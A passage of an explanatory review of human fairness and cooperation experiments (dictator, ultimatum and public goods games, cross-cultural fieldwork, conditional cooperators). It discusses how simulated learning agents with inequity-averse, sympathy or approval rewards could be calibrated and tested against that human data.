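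A likely explanation is that the available options change how a gift is judged. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the worst thing a dictator can do, but decent when the dictator could have taken money from the other player. A drive for approval, which could be innate, can produce this effect if the agent has learned to judge an action against the alternatives. One simple version would reward the agent for how far its gift exceeds the midpoint of the available range. In List's games the midpoint falls from $2.50 to $2 and then to zero, so the agent can get the same approval with a smaller gift.

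Earning the money has an even larger effect. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren reported in 2002 that fewer than a fifth of dictators gave nothing when the experimenters handed them the money, but 70 per cent or more gave nothing when they had earned it in a test. When the experimenters also could not tell who had given what, the figure rose to at least 95 per cent. In the ultimatum game, Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles. Proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, and then typically offered about a third of the money, roughly in proportion to what each side had paid. People therefore do not always use equality as their standard. A specification based on raw payoffs would have to be changed to compare each payoff with what the player is thought to deserve. Much of that judgement presumably comes from upbringing.

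Anonymity reduces giving even when nobody has earned the money. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in the 1990s that giving fell by about half under a double-blind procedure, in which not even the experimenter knows what an individual gave. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipient and learn something about them, average giving rose to 52 per cent. The first result suggests that approval accounts for a good part of ordinary giving. The remaining half is not necessarily due to sympathy, because Approval Reward as Byrnes defines it also operates when a person only imagines being seen. Bohnet and Frey's result could come from a higher *f* for a recipient the dictator has seen and knows something about, or from a stronger sense of being judged.

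### Learning agents that dislike inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built the Fehr–Schmidt terms into the reward function of reinforcement learners. Their agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Because agents collect apples at different moments, the researchers compared running totals that fade over time:

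*e*ₜ = γλ*e*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ

The discount factor γ and λ together set how quickly old apples stop counting. At each step, an agent loses reward equal to *a* times the average amount by which other agents' totals exceed its own, plus *b* times the average amount by which its total exceeds theirs.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if some of the five agents leave the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. Ordinary selfish learners failed to keep the apples growing. Groups of agents averse to earning more than others succeeded, with two agents regularly cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking destroys the orchard. A single agent averse to earning less than others could protect the orchard by fining them. Each fine took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, and the group lost a great deal of reward this way.

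The appendix to Hughes and colleagues' paper describes three games that are closer to laboratory experiments. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and one of them can press a button. In Dictate apples, the button sends that agent's remaining apples to the other. In Give apples, it gives the other agent extra apples at no loss to the first. In Take apples, it destroys the apples of the other agent, which started with twice as many. Selfish learners never pressed the button. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in the two giving games, and agents averse to being behind pressed it in the taking game. Hughes and colleagues note that this agrees with human giving, but it agrees only in direction, since they did not test whether agents gave as much as people do. Their Take game, unlike List's, also does not let the agent keep what it takes.

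The parameters don't carry over from the one-shot formula, either. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.05. In a one-shot dictator game, a player with *b* = 0.05 gives nothing, because *b* is far below ½. In the learning agent, however, a lead of one apple reduces the reward by *b* at the first step, *b*γλ at the next, and so on. If both agents collect nothing more, the total reduction is *b* / (1 − γλ). If γλ were 0.95, that total would be 1, enough to make giving worthwhile. Someone who takes *b* from human dictator games and uses it unchanged in such an agent could therefore create a far stronger aversion than the people had.

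The agents could also observe everyone's running total directly, so the experiment avoids Byrnes's symbol grounding problem. Agents averse to being ahead were easy to exploit, and they cooperated reliably only if most of the group shared the aversion. In later work, Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target ratio between its own reward and the average reward of the others, and varied the ratio across the population. They found that agents trained in mixed groups learned more general policies than agents trained among others like themselves. Mixed groups are closer to human variety, but a target ratio of payoffs still leaves out intentions.

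### Targets for a simulated agent

The manipulations distinguish between drives that produce similar averages. The table compares people with three simple agents: one with the Fehr–Schmidt reward, one with only Sympathy Reward towards strangers, and one that wants a real or imagined observer to think well of it and resents signs of contempt.

| Change to the game | People | Inequality aversion | Sympathy | Approval |
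|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator may also take | Fewer give | No change | No change | Fewer give |
| Nobody can trace the gift | Give about half as much | No change | No change | Gives less |
| Proposer had no fairer option | Reject less, but some still reject | No change | Never rejects | Rejects less, perhaps never |
| Proposer can enrich the other at no cost | Most choose the largest total | Equal payoffs | Largest total | Probably the largest total |

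The approval agent does best, but being the vaguest gives it an advantage. Its predictions depend on what it has learned to regard as mean or insulting, and a programmer could adjust that training until every row came out right. The programmer therefore has to fix the agent's fairness training, along with its reward function, before the test. It would be reasonable to calibrate on acceptance rates in the standard ultimatum game and giving in the standard dictator game, and hold out all the manipulations for testing. The inequality-averse agent would fail on Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher's four versions, because it predicts the same rejection rate for all of them, while people's rates ranged from 9 to 44 per cent.

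The score should be the change between two versions of a game. Agents may give more or less than people overall because they value apples or points differently, and part of that error cancels when the same agents play both versions. The human changes are imprecise, however. List's first two groups had 24 and 46 dictators, so the 90 per cent interval for the drop from 71 to 35 per cent runs from about 17 to 55 percentage points. A drop of 20 or 50 points among agents would be compatible with his data, so only the direction of the effect is a firm target.

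Even a well-established effect in adults need not be innate. Güth and Kocher describe the evidence from children as mixed, but overall it suggests that offers rise and disagreements become rarer as children grow up. In a 2007 ultimatum experiment, chimpanzees' behaviour nearly matched the selfish prediction. Most of the adults in these experiments were students in rich countries, and average offers elsewhere have been as low as 26 per cent, among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon.

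## Fairness across societies

Most of the ultimatum and dictator results above come from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) samples, a term Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced in 2010. They cited a survey of papers in leading psychology journals in which 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population.

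Students in different countries make similar offers in the ultimatum game. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, mention experiments in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta that found little variation. An innate sense of fairness would explain this, but so would students everywhere living rather similar lives, in which they deal with strangers and buy from shops. Testing more students can't separate the two explanations. Students also aren't typical of their own countries. In the dictator game they give less than adults outside universities, who in industrialised societies give 40 to 50 per cent on average, and most often half. An agent calibrated to the usual dictator game average of 28 per cent may therefore be matching the behaviour of one age group rather than that of adults in general.

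### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996, Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm clearings in the Amazon forest, made low offers in the ultimatum game. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders rejected only one of 21 offers. To test whether this result was an anomaly, twelve field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries, including foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to one another, played once, and divided at least a day's wage or its equivalent. The researchers published a summary in 2001 and a longer account in 2005.

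| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia | 57% | Not tested with real offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Hadza, foragers in Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Proposers did not commonly make the smallest possible offer in any society. Three of the groups also played the dictator game, where they gave 20 to 32 per cent on average, and all or nearly all of the players gave something. So pure selfishness does not explain behaviour in any of these societies, but the level of generosity varies between them.

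Many of the differences in how people played resemble how they share in daily life. In Lamalera, a designated person carefully divides each whale into shares for the crew and others in the community, and 63 per cent of proposers offered exactly half. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. The Hadza share meat too, but with complaints, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into their shelters. Hadza players made low offers and often rejected them. The Orma of Kenya called the public goods game "the harambee game", after the collections they hold for roads and schools. Richer households are expected to pay more towards a harambee, and richer Orma contributed more in the game, but they didn't offer more in the ultimatum game. This suggests that players sometimes treat a game like a familiar situation and follow its rules,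 in which case their scores reflect a specific learned rule more than general kindness.

The researchers adapted their procedures to local conditions, which weakens comparisons between sites. Lamalera, the site with the highest average, was also the only one where people divided cigarettes instead of cash, and the stake there was worth ten days' wages. But differences in procedure can't explain all the variation, because Henrich used the same protocol with three groups and got average offers of 26 per cent from the Machiguenga, 34 per cent from the Mapuche of Chile and 48 per cent from students in Los Angeles.

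Differences in innate drives are also an unlikely explanation. The Achuar and Quichua players came from one community in Ecuador, where the two groups often intermarry, and the researchers paired them at random. Yet Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent and Quichua proposers 25 per cent. Each group had only about 15 proposers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but people who share ancestors and a village can evidently make quite different offers.

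### Rejecting generous offers and punishing cooperators

Au and neighbouring Gnau responders rejected offers above half about as often as offers below it. Henrich and colleagues connect this with gift-giving in Melanesia, where accepting a large gift leaves the receiver indebted and subordinate. The Fehr–Schmidt model explains these rejections poorly. A responder offered 70 per cent would be ahead by 40 points and would reject only if *b*, the aversion to being ahead, exceeded 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. Someone with an aversion that strong would throw away money just to reduce a lead. It is more plausible that the Au have an ordinary dislike of low status and have learned that accepting a large gift lowers theirs.

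*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reports the same pattern elsewhere. The study, a second round of fieldwork, tested 1,762 adults from 15 populations with more uniform procedures. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more likely to reject an offer as it rose from half the sum to all of it. Responders stated in advance which offers they would refuse, so the researchers could measure this even where nobody offered more than half.

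Rejection of low offers was more regular. In every population, rejections became rarer as offers rose from nothing to half, but the rejection rate varied widely. Fewer than 15 per cent of people would refuse a tenth of the sum in five societies, while more than 60 per cent would in four others. The researchers also let an uninvolved third player pay a fifth of their money to punish a dictator. About 28 per cent of the Tsimane and Hadza would punish a dictator who gave nothing, compared with over 90 per cent of the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In more recent work, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues also describe this kind of punishment as widespread but varying with a society's environment and way of life.

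Even among students, behavior differs across societies when people can punish one another. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported a public goods experiment in 16 cities, in which members of four-person groups could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Students in every city punished people who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Athens and Muscat, they also often punished people who contributed as much or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. Some antisocial punishment may be revenge for earlier punishment, and some may come from a wish to humble people who contribute generously. Either way, an experimenter who wants an agent without spite should not expect it to reproduce the Athenian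 result.

### Markets, religion and community size

The fieldworkers tried to predict which societies would offer more. After the first round, they ranked the societies on how much people gain by cooperating outside the family (*C*), and on a combined index of market exchange, settlement size and political complexity (*M*). To do this, they stood in a line and swapped places until each was satisfied with the position of the society he or she had studied. The best-fitting equation was

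average offer = 0.261 + 0.021*C* + 0.012*M*

For Lamalera, with *C* = 7 and *M* = 9, the equation predicts an average offer of 52 per cent, and the actual average was 57. For the Machiguenga, with *C* = 1 and *M* = 4.5, it predicts 34 per cent, and the actual average was 26. It puts these two societies in the right order but understates the difference between them. Across all the societies, it accounts for about 47 per cent of the variation in average offers.

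For the second round, Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, replaced the subjective market ranking with the percentage of a household's calories that it buys. This ranged from zero among the Hadza to 100 in Accra and Missouri. Each increase of 20 percentage points was associated with offers 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Market integration accounted for 52 per cent of the variation between populations' average gifts in the dictator game, but the full statistical model explained only about 10 per cent of the variation between individual gifts.

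Followers of Christianity or Islam offered 6 to 10 points more than other participants in the dictator and ultimatum games. The evidence for this effect is weaker, since 89 per cent of the sample belonged to one of the two religions and the effect disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between continents. They call any conclusion about religion tentative.

People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. According to the model, the most common minimum acceptable offer rises from 0 to 50 per cent as a community grows from 50 people to 5,000. Henrich and colleagues suggest that gossip and reputation can keep people in line in a small community, while a large one has to rely on punishment. However, Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2010), in *The ‘spiteful’ origins of human cooperation*, report from a similar cross-cultural project that people in smaller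 societies gave less in the dictator game but were no less likely to punish in the ultimatum game. Because the two analyses disagree, it would be unwise to require simulated responders to reject more offers in larger communities.

None of these associations establishes a cause. Markets may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who already do so may find it easier to trade. If agents raised in a simulated market become fairer, that shows the first explanation could work, but not that it is what happened in Kenya or Ecuador.

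### Differences between villages

Lamba and Mace (2011), in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, objected that most earlier researchers had sampled one population per society, which mixed up cultural differences with environmental ones. They compared 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of India, using a public goods game and a task in which people took salt from a shared supply. They argued that the villages differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier work. Age and the size of a person's social network predicted contributions of money, while village size and the number of adult sisters a person had in the village predicted how people behaved in the salt task.

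In *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) reply that they sampled 58 communities in the first round and 34 in the second, and that more than half of their sites included several communities. They also divided the variation in the second round into two parts.

| Measure | Variation between sites | Variation between communities within sites |
|---|---|---|
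| Dictator gifts | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Ultimatum offers | 23.5% | 3.0% |
| Minimum acceptable ultimatum offer | 29.5% | 1.8% |

The rest of the variation is between individuals in the same community. Differences between Lamba and Mace's villages accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in contributions, which is at the high end of the last column but well below the share explained by differences between sites.

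This answers the claim that villages differ as much as societies, at least for ultimatum offers. Villages still matter, though. The same reply mentions that among the Tsimane of Bolivia, differences between communities made up 27 per cent of the variation in public goods contributions. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations*, a study of 720 people in 36 villages, linked cooperation in several games to how far women move from their home communities, which affects how many relatives live together. The dispute is about how much local conditions matter compared with norms, and Henrich and colleagues allow that norms may develop in response to local conditions. Neither side explains the variation by different innate drives. For a simulation, "an Aché upbringing" or "a Tsimane upbringing" is too coarse a label, because the agent grows up in one village, with particular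 relatives and neighbours.

Anonymous games may not measure cooperation in small-scale societies at all. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that earlier work in such societies had found little correspondence between these games and real cooperation. The study did find one after adapting the games so that players knew who would receive what. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, quoted in The Psychologist on the 2006 experiments, argued that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody, so anonymous punishment would have been too rare for natural selection to shape behaviour in it. If he is right, evolution has not specifically prepared our innate drives for these games, and how people play depends heavily on what they have learned. An agent should at least play one version in which it knows the recipient and one in which it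 doesn't.

### Differences within countries

In 2018 Armin Falk and colleagues published the Global Preferences Survey, for which interviewers questioned about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents said, among other things, how much of a windfall they would give to a good cause. Altruism differed clearly between countries, but these differences accounted for only about 12 per cent of its variation. The answers concern hypothetical money. The researchers also chose the questions because they predicted how students in Germany behaved in paid experiments, so the survey does not fully avoid the WEIRD problem.

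Its size nonetheless makes it hard to dispute that most of the variation is among people in the same country. A simulation of a society therefore needs agents that differ from one another, whether in the strength of their drives or in their experiences. Giving every agent the national average would leave out most of the variation the survey found. Countries also differ in moral judgments and in how often people return lost wallets, so the choice of society matters outside games too.

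### When children begin to differ

If adults differ across societies because of norms, young children should differ less, and they should diverge as they learn those norms. House, Silk and colleagues tested this in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013), with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults from six societies. When children had to give something up to be generous, they became less generous in every society as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as older children became more like the adults around them. When children didn't have to give anything up, generosity increased steadily with age and varied little between societies.

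In 2020 Bailey House and colleagues reported that adults' generosity in eight societies followed what other members of their society judged to be right. Children in all eight became more responsive to new norms in middle childhood, around the age when their own choices about giving something up for others began to differ between societies. In a separate study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, House's team found similar development in the willingness to punish selfishness. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) presents this as evidence that people share a universal psychology of norms, including a readiness to learn local rules.

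In a 2015 study, Peter Blake and colleagues tested how children respond to getting less than another child and to getting more. The study included 866 pairs of children from Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, in which case neither child got any. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected some divisions that gave the other child more. Children came to reject divisions that gave themselves more only in Canada, the United States and Uganda, and they did so at a later age.

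In Fehr–Schmidt terms, *a*, the aversion to being behind, looks like the better candidate for an innate drive, while *b*, the aversion to being ahead, looks more dependent on upbringing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to install only the pleasant parts of human fairness. The more widespread aversion, *a*, may be close to jealousy, which Byrnes has suggested could be the root of the sense of fairness. The aversion that makes people give up an advantage, *b*, appeared in under half of the societies. But *a* could also be learned, since most children have siblings or playmates who take more than their share, and children in the seven countries could have learned to object independently.

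### Three targets

An experimenter must turn these results into a number or pattern for the agent to match. The simplest choice is one society's average, such as the 48 per cent that students in Los Angeles offered in the ultimatum game. This is defensible only if the agent's simulated upbringing is meant to resemble those students' upbringing. Otherwise, the experimenter attributes the effects of their upbringing to an innate drive.

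The error can be large. In the earlier calibration example, an agent that gave a share *g* lost *α*(1 − 2*g*)² in reward, and its best gift was ½ − 1/(8*α*). Average dictator gifts in the second round of fieldwork ranged from 26 to 47 per cent. Matching the lowest average requires *α* = 0.52, and matching the highest *α* = 4.2. Taken literally, these values would mean that innate aversion to inequality is eight times as strong in one population as in another.

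A pooled average depends on how societies are weighted and can misrepresent individual ones, even if it looks fairer to humanity as a whole. Weighting the 15 societies of the first round equally gives an average offer of 39 per cent. Weighting every pair of players equally gives 40 per cent, but then a fifth of the weight falls on the Shona of Zimbabwe because researchers tested more of them. Quichua proposers offered 25 per cent and Lamalera proposers 57, so the equal-weight average is 14 points too high for the Quichua and 18 points too low for Lamalera. Nearly all the proposers in Lamalera offered half or more, so an agent that offers 39 per cent would be unusual there.

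The third target requires agents with the same drives, raised under different norms, to reproduce the differences observed between societies. The table applies this requirement to three imaginary agents, using only the sites with the lowest and highest results.

| | Raised under Quichua norms | Raised under Lamalera norms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 57% | 41% |
| Agent that ignores norms | 41% | 41% | 41% |
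| Agent that reverses them | 57% | 25% | 41% |
| Agent that learns them | 28% | 54% | 41% |

All three agents match the pooled average exactly, including the one that reverses the two societies' norms. Only the last agent passes the third target with a margin of 5 points. Matching the spread alone would also be too weak a test, because the agent that reverses the norms has exactly the human range.

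### What the third target demands

The experimenter must keep the reward function fixed and vary only the simulated upbringing. The upbringing must include companions who share or withhold things, react to stinginess, and differ from village to village. Its details should come from ethnographic descriptions, not from the offers the agents will later have to match, because telling agents raised in the "Quichua" world that 25 per cent is the proper offer would give them the answer.

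The reward function also needs somewhere for the norm to enter. One way is to replace equality with *n*, the share the agent has learned to regard as right:

*r* = (1 − *g*) − 4*α*(*n* − *g*)²

The best gift is now *n* − 1/(8*α*). With *α* fixed at 4, an agent gives 26 per cent if *n* is 0.29 and 47 per cent if *n* is 0.50, so one drive of constant strength can produce both ends of the human range. But a suitable *n* would fit any other average equally well. The specification is therefore testable only if researchers measure *n* separately, by asking people in each society what a person ought to give, much as House's team asked adults which choices were right. They could then estimate *α* from the gap between that answer and actual giving, and a similar *α* everywhere would support the idea of a common drive.

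Small samples limit how strict the comparison can be. Assuming individual offers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average offer of 15 Quichua proposers has a standard error of 3.9 points. Its 90 per cent interval extends 6.4 points on either side, so even a perfect agent would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points. Comparing all the sites at once is more sensible. The experimenter can plot the agents' averages against the human ones and estimate the slope, which is 0 for an agent that ignores norms and 1 for a perfect agent. Some sites should be held out of the calibration as a test.

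### Spread without a social drive

A flexible learner could pass this test without caring about anyone. Suppose responders in one village refuse anything below 25 per cent and those in another refuse anything below 50. A selfish proposer who learns this will offer 25 in the first village and 50 in the second. In a commentary printed with the 2005 article, the economist Ken Binmore argues that a group that gets close to one of the ultimatum game's many equilibria by trial and error may stay there for a long time. Selfish responders can help keep it there, because once proposers have stopped making low offers, responders who would refuse them lose nothing and have no reason to change. Groups with different histories could then have different customs even if all their members want only money.

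The fieldwork gives some evidence that this does not fully explain human offers. In the first round, the average offer was higher than the most profitable offer in every society where the researchers could estimate the latter, though the difference was uncertain in about half of these societies. Risk aversion did not explain the excess well, but a cautious proposer unsure which offers responders will refuse might still offer a little extra for selfish reasons.

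The dictator game is a better control. A selfish agent that understands its rules gives nothing wherever it grew up, while average gifts in the second round were never below 26 per cent. However, an agent raised where stinginess is punished may have learned to value sharing itself, as the simulated animal in the first section learned to prefer a tree. It would then go on sharing even with its learning switched off for the test. The experimenter should therefore also run a version with learning switched on and no punishment, in which a selfish agent should gradually stop giving while an agent with a suitable social drive continues.

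An imitator is harder to rule out because it copies whatever the people around it do, so it will reproduce the differences between societies in every game it has watched, with or without punishment. A norm that goes against the supposed drive might expose it. If raised in a village where everyone refuses equal offers and accepts tiny ones, an imitator would easily do the same, whereas an agent with an innate aversion to getting less than others should learn the custom slowly or incompletely. Fieldworkers have found no such village. In all 15 populations of the second round, people refused low offers more often than equal ones, and this common pattern is better evidence about a shared drive than the variation between populations. However, people might be quite able to learn the opposite custom, and such villages may be missing because communities that followed it did too badly to survive.

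## Different types of cooperator in public goods experiments

In the cross-cultural fieldwork, most of the variation was between individuals in the same community. Economists have studied such differences closely in the public goods game, sorting people into types by how their contributions depend on what others contribute. Matching the mix of types is a stricter test of a simulation than matching the average contribution.

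### The game and its payoffs

In the standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Player *i*, who contributes *g*ᵢ, earns

πᵢ = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄)

A contributed token returns 0.4 to the player who gave it, a loss of 0.6, so a player earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. But the token also pays 0.4 to each of the other three players, so the group gains 0.6. If the players contribute 4, 5, 6 and 8 tokens, the project holds 23 tokens and pays everyone 9.2. The player who gave 4 ends with 25.2, and the player who gave 8 ends with 21.2. If all four gave everything, they would earn 32 each, and if nobody gave anything, they would each keep their 20.

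### Contribution schedules

Someone who contributes 5 tokens may always give 5, or may expect the others to give 5 and want to match them. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, separated these cases with the strategy method, in which people state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Each of 44 Zurich students first chose an ordinary contribution. They then filled in a table stating how much they would give if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll selected one member of each group whose contribution was set by the table, while the other three gave their ordinary contributions, so any entry could affect real earnings. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from a good reputation.

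Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 were free riders, who entered zero every time. Six raised their contributions until the others gave about 10 tokens and then lowered them again, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly, and the conditional cooperators gave more than the others in 12 per cent of their entries.

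*Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and made the definitions stricter, because earlier researchers had applied them inconsistently. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, while very few people gave a constant positive amount. The shares differ between samples. In 2008 Martin Kocher and colleagues classified 81 per cent of their American participants as conditional cooperators, compared with 42 per cent of the Japanese and 44 per cent of the Austrians, with about 36 people in each country.

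Unconditional cooperators are rare, which is a problem for the simplest sympathy drive. Suppose an agent's reward is its own earnings plus *w* times the total earnings of the other three. Another token costs the agent 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, so it gives everything if *w* is above 0.5 and nothing if *w* is below 0.5, regardless of what they contribute. The Fehr–Schmidt reward does better because it can make the agent's giving depend on theirs. If the others all give the same amount and the agent gives less, another token costs it 0.6 and reduces its lead over each of them by 1. The agent therefore matches them if *b*, its aversion to being ahead, exceeds 0.6, and otherwise gives nothing. Many people give somewhat less than the others do, and neither reward reproduces this. Raising *w* when the others give more would make the agent's sympathy conditional, but its giving would still jump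 from nothing to everything at some point, unless each further token added less to its reward than the last.

### How stable the types are

Fischbacher and colleagues asked their students to fill in a hypothetical table again after the experiment and got almost identical answers, but only a short time had passed. Stefan Volk, Christian Thöni and Winfried Ruigrok repeated the measurement over five months and found that the share of each type was stable, but individuals' own types were less stable.

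In *Conditional cooperation*, Eichenseer and Moser (2019) had 232 Americans complete a contribution table for a public goods game and play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player could respond to the first. Of the 134 people who cooperated in the dilemma only if the first player did, 93 per cent were also conditional cooperators in the public goods game, compared with 79 per cent of all participants. Overall, 71 per cent of people were classified the same way in both games, as conditional cooperators or not, compared with the 55 per cent expected if their answers in the two games were unrelated. Of the 78 who always defected in the dilemma, 44 were conditional cooperators in the public goods game.

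The category of conditional cooperators may be too broad. Francesco Fallucchi, Andrew Luccasen and Theodore Turocy use a computer to group similar schedules, and distinguish strong conditional cooperators, who match others one for one, from weak ones. In Eichenseer and Moser's data, almost 80 per cent of the strong group but only half of the weak group also cooperated conditionally in the dilemma. *The determinants of trust*, which covers large samples from six countries, uses the slope of each person's schedule instead of categories.

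Conditional cooperation also depends on payoffs. Baader, Gächter and colleagues found more of it when defecting gained a person less and hurt the other player more. In a second study, with 64 games per person, most people placed a positive weight on others' payoffs. They regard conditional cooperation as a product of incentives and preferences, not as a fixed trait. A simulated agent should therefore come to match others because of its drives, not because a programmer wrote "match the others" into its reward function. The test is whether the agent changes its behaviour as people do when the payoffs change. The size of that change is uncertain, though, since *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports no significant increase in contributions when the project paid more.

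### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and colleagues attribute the decline of contributions in repeated games to the mix of types, without assuming that anyone's preferences change. Suppose conditional cooperators start with 10 tokens and then respond to the other three players' average contribution in the previous round. The table shows each conditional cooperator's contribution.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
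|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who match exactly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Four who give 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Three who match exactly, one free rider | 10 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three who give 90%, one free rider | 10 | 6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Either a free rider or a small selfish bias is enough to make contributions decline. With both, contributions collapse faster than they usually do among people. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) combined data from 237 games with 17,940 participants. Contributions averaged 49 per cent of the endowment at first and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. People may revise their expectations more slowly than the agents in the table, which consider only the last round.

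At that rate, contributions would be about 27 per cent in round 10, above the 5 to 25 per cent range that Bin Tareaf accepted as human. The averages aren't directly comparable, because the 237 games had different returns and between 2 and 100 players, and contributions fell faster with lower returns and in smaller groups. An experimenter should therefore take the target from games with the same group size, return and number of rounds as the simulation.

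### Costly punishment

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed this pattern in 2000 by letting players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. In groups that stayed together, players contributed on average about 85 per cent of their endowment with punishment and 38 per cent without it. In groups that were reshuffled every round, the averages were about 58 and 19 per cent.

A free rider who keeps all 20 tokens gains 20 × 0.6 = 12 points compared with contributing them all, so an expected loss above 12 makes full contribution worthwhile. In Bin Tareaf's version, each point spent on punishment removes three from the target, so three players who each spend 2 points remove 18, which exceeds the free rider's gain. If the free rider contributes everything in the next round, each punisher gets 8 more points, so even a selfish player may find punishment profitable in a group that stays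 together. Among strangers, punishment brings almost no such return, but Fehr and Gächter's participants punished anyway.

Punishment among strangers is therefore better evidence of a drive to punish, though Byrnes might want to leave that drive out, along with the one that leads people to reject ultimatum offers. Some people also punish generous contributors, for example in Athens and Muscat. Bin Tareaf notes that his human reference value for punishment comes from a single experiment, so it is a weak basis for a numerical target.

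### Are conditional cooperators confused?

A player who misunderstands the payoffs may contribute without wanting to help anyone. To test for this, experimenters replace the other players with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution. Houser and Kurzban did so more than twenty years ago in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) found the same types of cooperator when people played with computers as when they played with other people. Players who misunderstood how to maximize their income also tended to cooperate more, and standard control questions did not ensure understanding.

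On this view, contributions fall because people gradually learn from their own earnings that giving is costly. Burton-Chellew and West measure how easy this is by the share of a player's possible range of earnings that the player controls. With *N* players and a return of *m* per token, where *m* is below 1, it is

influence = (1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*N* − 1)]

In the standard game, a player's influence over their own earnings is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or one third. In larger groups, other people's contributions make the cost of one's own harder to notice. Burton-Chellew and West asked 216 people to put coins into a "black box" without telling them that their inputs affected other participants. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, where influence was 43 per cent, inputs fell from 46 to 15 per cent over 16 rounds. When influence was only 11 or 12 per cent, inputs ended just above 50 per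 cent. Across the 237 ordinary games, contributions also fell faster when players had more influence.

In some games, players get back more than one token for each token they contribute, so both selfish and generous players should contribute everything. People nevertheless began by contributing about 66 per cent of their tokens, which suggests misunderstanding, though spite could also explain it. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) reported in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* that showing players their own payoffs reduced contributions most, whether or not they could also see what others gave.

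Researchers then disputed how well people understand the game after better instruction. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and Wang (2024) made participants answer control questions correctly before continuing. Afterwards only 2.5 to 4 per cent failed a question about how to maximize earnings. Participants gave more to humans than to computers, and the distribution of types differed between the two. But in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 per cent in one of the two studies still wrongly thought that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that there was no comparison group with ordinary instructions,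 and that people still contributed substantially to computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may apply social norms even to computers.

Other evidence is hard to explain by confusion alone. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which strategies maximize individual and group income, and found no significant effect on contributions. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) found that simple learning did not reproduce the pattern usually attributed to conditional cooperators. Economists have also tested strong conditional cooperators in games where matching others' contributions makes everyone better off only at some contribution levels. Most of these cooperators matched only at those levels, so they seem to have understood the incentives.

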